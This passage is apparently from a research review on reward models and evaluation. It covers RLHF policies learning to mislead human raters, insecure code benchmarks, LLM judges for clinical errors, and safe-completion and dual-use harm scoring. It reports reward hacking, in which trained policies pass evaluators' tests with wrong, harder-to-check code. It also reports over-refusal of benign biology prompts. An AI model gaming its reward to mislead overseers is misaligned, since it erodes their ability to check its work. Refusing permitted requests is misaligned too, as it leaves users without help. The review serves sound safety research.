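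In programming, the policy had learned to pass the kind of tests people write. After training, its wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas before training they typically failed the first. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to check by reading. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing every available test, correctness improved and acceptance of wrong programs rose much less. This suggests that the gaps in the reward caused most of the effect.

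### Faults in the experiment

Part of this evidence has not held up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading passages had been cut to a fraction of their length during training. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from what was left. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. The policy could therefore rarely find the right answer, and the reward models had no passage to check its answers against, so training could mainly make the answers more persuasive.

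Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both the policy and the reward model the full passages. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

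*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that popular training software often truncates text and that withholding the passage imitates a rater with no time to read it. But a hurried rater can still look up a quotation in the passage, which the reward model was not given, so the reading results are poor evidence about ordinary training.

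The programming result is better supported. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on answer length may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. The critics say they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming effect, but they didn't rerun that experiment. The result also comes from ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rates only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

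### From wrong code to insecure code

In the programming experiment, the reward and the evaluators both relied on a few simple inputs, so the evaluators were badly placed to catch flaws that the reward had missed. A rater checking for security flaws has the same limitation if they try only the name Smith on the customer lookup function.

Vulnerabilities would not necessarily become more common. A program that passes two easy tests is easier to find than a correct one, so Wen and colleagues' policy could earn more reward by learning shortcuts. But the vulnerable lookup function is no easier to write than the safe one, and both return the right rows for Smith, so a reward based on such tests doesn't favor either.

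Training might instead make existing flaws harder to notice. If a policy learns to write tangled code, raters have to spend their time working out what it does, and fewer will spot a missing check. The vulnerability rate stays the same, but the next round of preference labels penalizes the flaws less. This could be a form of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. The scenario extrapolates from the work of Wen and colleagues, who didn't look for vulnerabilities.

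### The same model before and after training

The direct test would compare how often a model writes vulnerable code immediately before and after preference training, using the same requests. None of the available comparisons isolates that step.

*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) provides the closest evidence, as a by-product of studying insecure instructions placed in code comments. Its control condition, without such instructions, gives vulnerability rates for base models, which have only had pretraining, and for instruction-tuned models. Three model families appear in both forms.

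| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro | 4.4% | 1.7% |

The 3.0% is the difference between two other published figures for that model. The rate is lower after tuning in every family, but only Granite's drop is clearly larger than the margin of error. Instruction tuning can combine supervised examples with preference training, and these figures don't separate their effects. The rates are below 5%, so the tasks seem to have offered few opportunities for a flaw.

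Comparisons between model generations suggest the opposite. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) reports that GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that Llama 3 models did so more often than CodeLlama, which is based on Llama 2. But the generations also differ in pretraining data and instruction tuning, and CodeLlama is specialized for code. The study covers only eight models and warns against treating the association as causal.

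Training can also make code less secure when no reward favours vulnerable code. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on online comments that contained no code, then had the models write simple Python functions. The rate of reported vulnerabilities rose by 16% in relative terms after training on ordinary comments and by 34% after training on toxic ones. The programs worked as well as before, or better. Security worsened more in the general-purpose Llama than in the code-specialised Qwen, and it worsened further with longer training.

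This was supervised fine-tuning on a single kind of text, whereas post-training normally mixes many kinds, including code. The measure is also loose, because Wu, Li and colleagues counted errors and warnings from Pylint, a general code checker, alongside those from the security analyser Bandit. Some of the increase may therefore be untidy code. Still, the result suggests that updating a model's weights may change the vulnerability rate even though, according to the calculation about selection, choosing among finished answers with a neutral reward does not.

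### Preference training on security pairs

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, found that training on preference labels that favour secure code reduced vulnerabilities, but only slightly. They inserted vulnerabilities into working solutions to programming problems and paired each vulnerable version with a clean one, which gave 3,145 pairs. They then trained six models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the clean program; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the pairs; and both methods, one after the other.

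| Share of secure programs | Before | DPO | Supervised | Supervised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.4% | 80.9% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 71.7% | 73.3% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 75.3% | 76.6% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 71.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.1% | 72.7% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.2% | 71.9% | 86.8% | 86.4% |

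Supervised training raised the share of secure code by 13 to 17 points, and DPO alone raised it by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Adding DPO after supervised training changed the share by less than one point in either direction.

Yin and colleagues explain the weak effect with a small example. A policy gives three possible answers with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the training data contain only one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO compares the probabilities of those two answers, relative to their starting values. If the second answer's probability falls to zero, so does the loss, even if the first answer's probability has dropped to 0.2 and the third's has risen to 0.8. If the third answer is vulnerable, training on correctly labelled preferences has made the policy less secure.

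In the experiments, training on the reward didn't make hidden flaws more common on average, since the share of secure programs rose in all six models. The gains were small, but a standard preference method improved StarCoder2's security far more with the DiSCo pairs, so small gains aren't typical of all preference training. Yin and colleagues used algorithm puzzles with artificially added flaws, and these puzzles may have had little in common with the test requests. They also didn't report whether the programs in the security test worked, so part of the large gain from supervised training could come from programs that avoid risky operations by doing less.

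In the same work, Yin and colleagues trained models on pairs in which the shorter of two working solutions was preferred, and scored the results on conciseness. Running the security test on those models would show whether learning to write shorter code had also made them leave out checks and so harmed security.

### Working code without the defences

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test, shows that models still write code that works but is vulnerable after full post-training. The benchmark has 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, an agent fills in a function, writes a whole file or rebuilds a larger part of a project from a description that never mentions security. Hidden tests then check whether the program works and whether a known attack succeeds.

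The six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure on only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score. Every task is built around a real vulnerability, and the selection favoured complicated cases, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary code is vulnerable.

The researchers suggest that training agents to pass tests could be responsible. Such training can produce more vulnerable code without favouring it. Suppose 40% of a policy's programs work, and a quarter of those are secure. Then 30% of all its programs work but are vulnerable. If training raises the working share to 90% and a quarter of the working programs are still secure, 67.5% work but are vulnerable. Users throw away broken programs and deploy working ones, so they would end up with more than twice as many vulnerable programs.

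An audit of 120 failed attempts, 20 per agent, found several patterns. Kimi K3 came closest to what test-focused training might produce. It did little beyond what the description spelled out, and its programs were "functionally thorough with the defenses missing". In one task it had to import uploaded files written in YAML, a common text format for data. It ran 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but it failed all four security tests because it used a standard loader that lets an uploaded file determine which Java objects the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted loader and passed both sets of tests.

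Other failures look more like effects of pretraining. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. GLM-5.3 tended to allow anything the description left unclear. Many of Qwen3.8-Max's failures were programs that froze or ran too slowly.

The benchmark also provides evidence on whether security competes with other goals. Wu, Ge and colleagues reran four agents with one added sentence asking for secure as well as functional code.

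| Agent | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |

Three of the agents wrote far more secure code when the request mentioned security than when it didn't, with almost no loss of function. In the main test, secure solutions mostly took about as many steps as vulnerable ones. For many of these flaws, then, security and function don't trade off in the way Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem requires.

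The reminder hardly helped with flaws that depend on an unstated rule, such as which data a page may reveal. In the main test, 34.3% of the six agents' combined attempts at memory-safety tasks were secure, where the defence is usually a local check, but only 0.7% were secure on tasks where the program could expose private information. A reward based on ordinary function tests would not teach a policy such rules, but a policy might equally have failed to learn them before post-training. Wu, Ge and colleagues tested only the finished models, so to distinguish these explanations the companies would need to run the benchmark on versions of each model saved before and after reinforcement learning.

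## Whether the problem is harder in medicine, chemistry and biology

Code suits all three views unusually well because developers can run a program, attack it and repair it, and public projects keep records of flaws and their fixes. Advice about a drug dose or a laboratory procedure is much harder to examine in these ways. Nobody can give a patient the wrong dose to find out whether the advice was safe, and some harm appears only weeks later. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark for safety in scientific laboratories, says that hazards there are often subtle and their consequences typically irreversible.

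Each view is therefore harder to act on in these fields. Developers who want better-informed raters have to pay clinicians and chemists. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, cites a study in which physicians took about ten minutes to assess one summary of a patient's records, while an LLM judge took 22 seconds. Developers who want training pairs that isolate one harm may have to write the errors themselves. Developers who prefer tests to opinions have to find something other than a running program to test.

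Unsafe errors are easier to start with because they resemble vulnerabilities in code. If an answer overlooks a drug allergy, for example, a specialist can give a better one.

### Planting errors in clinical work

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in correct clinical work and counted how often six LLM judges detected them. The study reports results for all but one of its planned hypotheses.

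The tasks take place in a simulated hospital record system, where an AI agent looks up test results and orders drugs, tests and referrals. Ghafouri collected 193 runs verified as correct, 56 of them scripted from reference solutions, and made copies with one error in each. This gave 416 faulty runs with eight types of error. The errors include acting on the wrong patient, multiplying a dose by ten, skipping a laboratory test that has to come before an order, and reporting a value that contradicts the record.

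Fixed rules assigned each error a grade for the harm it could do in real care, from S0 (no plausible effect on the patient) to S3 (could cause permanent harm or death). A tenfold overdose is S3 and a tenfold underdose is S2. No clinician reviewed these grades, and only 12 errors are S3.

Each judge assessed the faulty and correct versions separately. Ghafouri then calculated the paired discrimination:

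Δ = (pairs where the judge flags only the faulty run − pairs where it flags only the correct run) / all pairs

Suppose that in 100 pairs a judge flags only the faulty run 60 times, only the correct run 5 times, both runs 20 times and neither 15 times. It catches 80% of the errors but also flags 25% of the correct runs, so Δ is 0.55. A judge that flags every run catches all the errors, but its Δ is zero. GPT-4o would have had a low Δ in the CoV-Eval test, where it called nearly every program vulnerable.

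The table shows average results when the judges were told to check each step. In each row after the first, the judges could read everything from the row before, plus something new.

| What the judge read | Δ, error leaves the final answer unchanged | Δ, error changes the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
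| Plus the record system's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The first figure had to be close to zero, since no judge can tell two identical answers apart. But the judges did no better when the error had changed the answer, because they had no record to check the answer against. Scoring final answers alone would have given the agent the same reward for careful and careless work.

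Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch, with a Δ of 0.45 even when the judges could read everything. Adding the agent's reasoning worsened detection of these errors by 0.18. Ghafouri also reviewed 40 verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the judge wrote that the value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway. For code, security accuracy could not distinguish judges that missed an error from those that noticed it and still passed the run.

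Medical training did not help. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, had a Δ of 0.73, compared with 0.81 for the general model. It also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, which every other judge caught when shown the full run.

A rule-based checker did some of what security tests do for code. It caught all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory test, which the benchmark's own grader accepted. But it missed all 60 wrong medical codes, each of which a majority of the judges caught. The checker alone found 71% of the errors, the majority of judges found 87%, and the two together found 97%. Runs had to pass the checker to count as correct, so these results cannot be used to estimate how often it would reject good work.

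False alarms would matter in practice because real errors are rarer than planted ones. If 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the warnings from the best single judge would be right. The study also covers only short tasks in one simulated system. Its judges are all open-weight models, so stronger judges might do better.

### How closely judges agree with clinicians

Most health advice has no structured record to check it against, so researchers compare automated judges' verdicts with clinicians'. Agreement is sometimes high. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge classified 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant and matched the physicians on 93.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.852.

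In *TAF-MED* (2026), two physicians labeled 1,200 answers to users who said they planned to treat themselves. GPT-4o matched the physicians' agreed labels on 94.3% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.895. But most answers were clearly safe or unsafe. On the 48 borderline ones, which the physicians also found hardest, GPT-4o's F1 score was only 0.583.

Safety can be harder to agree on than other qualities. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of judges scored within one point of clinicians on 93% of ratings for conversational quality but 79% for clinical safety, the lowest rate among six criteria. On average, the judges were almost a point stricter than the clinicians on safety.

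Judges were too strict in some other studies and too lenient in others. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a judge called 44% of 120 clinical answers unsafe, while a majority of physicians objected to only 6.7% of them. The judge caught every answer the physicians objected to, but 85% of its warnings were wrong by their standard. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), the judge rated 61 of 88 conversations "strong", while medically trained annotators rated 42 "strong" after settling their disagreements. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on the same 50 items.

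A judge does harm in training when its strictness varies with the answer or the criterion. Being equally strict with every answer would do no harm, because only the difference between two rewards counts. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and it recommends checking a judge against physicians on each criterion separately.

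The closest comparisons between automated judges and experts on laboratory work are small. *FUSE* (2026) had three experts in chemical and biological safety score 50 responses for harm, and the judge ranked the responses in a broadly similar order (rank correlation 0.627). *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had eight materials scientists rate 20 AI-written recipes for making materials. GPT-4o's ratings showed no significant agreement with theirs on whether the equipment was suitable or the recipe feasible, both of which can affect safety.

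### What clinicians prefer and what they rate as safe

Experts can also supply the preference labels. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians' preferences reflect their own views on safety. In 5,168 comparisons, a clinician chose the better of two answers and rated both for harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities.

The clinician rated the preferred answer as more harmless in 54.0% of pairs, equally harmless in 42.0%, and less harmless in 4.0%. When clinicians saw a difference in harmlessness, they therefore chose the safer answer about 93% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. They cite the 4.0% and the 46.0% of pairs in which the preferred answer was no more harmless, but the 46.0% includes the 4.0%, and the rest are ties.

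Ties cause most of the problem here, as they did when developers compared code for CodePrefBench. In the tied pairs, the clinicians chose on other grounds, which the labels don't record. Collecting the safety ratings as well would solve this if the clinicians noticed the harm.

Elhassan and colleagues also report that length, clarity and completeness explain slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness do. Their measure of fit is 0.588 for the first group, 0.551 for the second and 0.731 for all features together, so the two groups overlap heavily in what they explain. The same clinician rated clarity and safety at the same time, so a good overall impression may have raised both ratings.

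### Reward models for medical reasoning

The studies so far concern judges and raters, but *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models. These reward models score each step of an answer, as SecCodePRM does for code.

Zheng and colleagues planted 14 types of errors in step-by-step solutions to medical questions. For example, they removed a safety check, ignored the patient's circumstances or changed a number. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the results. The test has 6,500 questions, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The researchers trained a reward model, based on Qwen3-8B, on another 6,870 questions.

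In the faulty solutions, this model flagged 75.7% of the wrong steps and accepted 95.2% of the correct ones. It caught 97.5% of wrong quantities, but 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites, where a solution skips a step that later steps depend on. The best reward model trained for mathematics flagged only 31.7% of all wrong steps.

Ghafouri cites a result on AI-written clinical notes in which judges could detect added or altered content but were near chance at detecting omissions. Omissions are hard to spot in code too, as with the missing check on the invoice page.

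Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments that bear on the competing views. In one, they compared removing the training examples that had missing safety checks with removing the same number of similar examples without that error. Keeping the relevant examples raised detection of missing safety checks by 20 points, which suggests that training on other errors is only a partial substitute. Neither Themis-RM nor SecCoderX was tested this way on a type of vulnerability.

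In the other experiment, the model was trained on labels that no physician had reviewed. It caught 70.1% of wrong steps instead of 76.7%, and raised false alarms in 5.6% of entirely correct solutions instead of 2.1%. So both the choice of examples and the expertise behind the labels affected its accuracy.

The reward model was less useful for choosing answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 solutions was less accurate than a simple majority vote in five of six settings, though using the scores to weight the vote improved accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 points. Zheng and colleagues do not report training a policy on these scores. The errors they tested were also constructed, so real mistakes may be harder or easier to catch.

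### When a better answer is more dangerous

A specialist marks down vulnerable code because it is flawed, but dual-use content can be dangerous without containing any errors. Given one vague, partly wrong answer about a hazardous substance and another that is complete and correct, a chemist who rates quality will prefer the second, which would also help an attacker more. Hiring better chemists to compare answers on quality would strengthen the reward for the more dangerous answer.

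Developers have mostly dealt with this by training models to refuse some requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why OpenAI moved away from that approach. Refusal training depends on the apparent intent of the request, and harmful requests can look innocent. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a blunter request for the same information.

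Safe-completion training scores the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between answering in full, giving only general guidance, and declining with an explanation and safer alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for compliance with OpenAI's written safety policy. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the final reward is their product:

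reward = helpfulness × safety

The policy can score as helpful by doing what the user asked or, when that would be unsafe, by offering something else useful. The scores in this table are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail, recognised as a serious violation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full detail, mistaken for a minor violation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| General overview with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
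| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the scores gives any answer with a safety score of zero a total of zero, however helpful it is. Under a weighted sum such as SecureCodeRL's, the first answer would still earn more than half the maximum. But the second row shows that if the safety model underestimates the danger, training favours the detailed answer over the overview.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some harmless ones. In a controlled comparison, one model received refusal training and an otherwise similar model received safe-completion training. They were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model's safe answers scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

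GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, was both safer and more helpful than o3. Of its unsafe answers on biology, 14.7% posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only the unsafe answers, and the two models differ in much more than safety training, so the controlled experiment is better evidence. In that experiment, helpfulness in biology increased but the share of safe answers did not.

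Another model graded the answers in these tests. In a separate check using 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, people rated 90% of answers from the controlled safe-completion model as safe, against 87% for its counterpart. Yuan and colleagues chose these reviewers for their record on knowledge work, which doesn't guarantee that they would recognise a dangerous laboratory method.

### Breaking harm into parts

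Specialists also find it hard to say how harmful an answer is. In *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral candidates with relevant expertise assessed answers to 173 high-risk scientific questions. Each assessment took almost an hour and a half, plus time for review. Their agreement on overall harm was only 0.571, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more on the narrower questions of how usable the instructions were and how much the answer added to what was already public.

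Li and colleagues therefore combine separate ratings:

harm = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the severity of the hazard in the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 otherwise. E (executability) and N (net-new risk) each range from 1 to 4. If the hazard is rated 4 and the answer gets 3 for executability and 2 for net-new risk, the harm score is 4 × 5/8, or 2.5.

To rate executability, a language model writes a ten-item checklist of what a working procedure would need, and then looks for each item in the answer. For new risk, it extracts up to ten technical claims, searches for them online and in specialist databases, and assesses how hard it would be to assemble the same information from public sources. The table compares this method with a judge that only gives a rating, and both use Gemini 3.1 Pro.

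| Rating | Experts with each other | Plain judge with experts | SciHazard's method with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability | 0.820 | 0.548 | 0.764 |
| Net-new risk | 0.775 | 0.397 | 0.722 |
| Combined harm | 0.848 | 0.147 | 0.774 |

The last row exaggerates the method's advantage, because Li and colleagues calculated the experts' combined score with the same formula the method uses, and the plain judge did not use it. The first two rows are a fairer comparison, and the method still does much better in them.

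Li and colleagues also altered critical values in harmful answers so that the procedures would no longer work. SciHazard's average score fell by 27%, while scores from judges that gave one overall rating barely changed. A mistake can therefore make a dual-use answer safer, and a judge needs scientific knowledge to detect it. Another existing method's scores fell by more than half when the researchers only added safety warnings. A policy trained on those scores could learn to add warnings and leave the dangerous content in place. Judges can also overestimate harm. The judge in *FUSE* scored responses 18.4 points higher than the experts did.

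SciHazard's score can penalise safe completions. The lowest possible ratings for executability and new risk still add up to 2, so a harmless overview of a topic with a hazard rating of 4 gets a harm score of 1 unless it counts as a refusal. Average scores therefore favour models that refuse often, even if their remaining answers are more dangerous.

### Measuring refusals instead of danger

A simpler test measures only whether a model provides the requested information. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), biologists and biosecurity specialists wrote 542 prompts in three tiers. Models should refuse 249 of them for almost everyone, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and answer the other 144 freely.

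In BioTIER, experts decide how dangerous the requested information is when they write the prompt, so the three language models that judge the answer vote only on whether it contains what the user asked for. Generic information offered instead counts as a refusal, so safe completions get full credit on dangerous prompts. BioTIER does not measure whether an answer is accurate or would work.

Refusal rates on the restricted prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4% across 52 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, but it answered only 76.3% of the benign prompts, while most models answered over 98%. A model can, however, refuse more restricted prompts without refusing many more benign ones. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro some weeks later, its refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% on restricted prompts and had hardly changed on benign ones.

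The models also shared a weakness. One topic, which the researchers don't name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the restricted prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. Comparing the models would not have revealed this weakness, because nearly all of them had it.

### Which remedies carry over from code

Most of the remedies also apply to unsafe errors in these fields. Planting faults, a technique from software testing, gives researchers pairs with known answers even where natural examples are scarce. Targeted training data and specialist review both improved Zheng and colleagues' reward model. Automatic checks work where there is a structured record to compare with, as in Ghafouri's hospital system, but there is often no such record for free-form advice.

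Dual-use content in medicine, chemistry and biology can't be repaired the way insecure code can, by making a program secure while keeping it working. A developer who pairs a detailed answer with a general one has to decide how much usefulness to give up, so a separate safety criterion matters more in these fields than in code.

Evaluators can test code by trying an attack, but a conclusive test in these fields would require carrying out the dangerous procedure. SciHazard instead uses checklists and searches, which still produce estimates. BioTIER's middle tier depends on verifying who the user is, a step with no equivalent in tests of code. A reward model cannot learn the user's identity from the text of two answers.

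Tests of reward models themselves are also more advanced in medicine, where Zheng and colleagues measured which clinical errors their model misses. For dual-use content, Li and colleagues compared judges with experts, Marshall and colleagues tested finished models, and Yuan and colleagues measured how policies behaved after training. None of these three studies reports how closely a reward model's safety scores match those of biologists or chemists, although in safe-completion training one such score determines whether a detailed answer receives the full reward or none.
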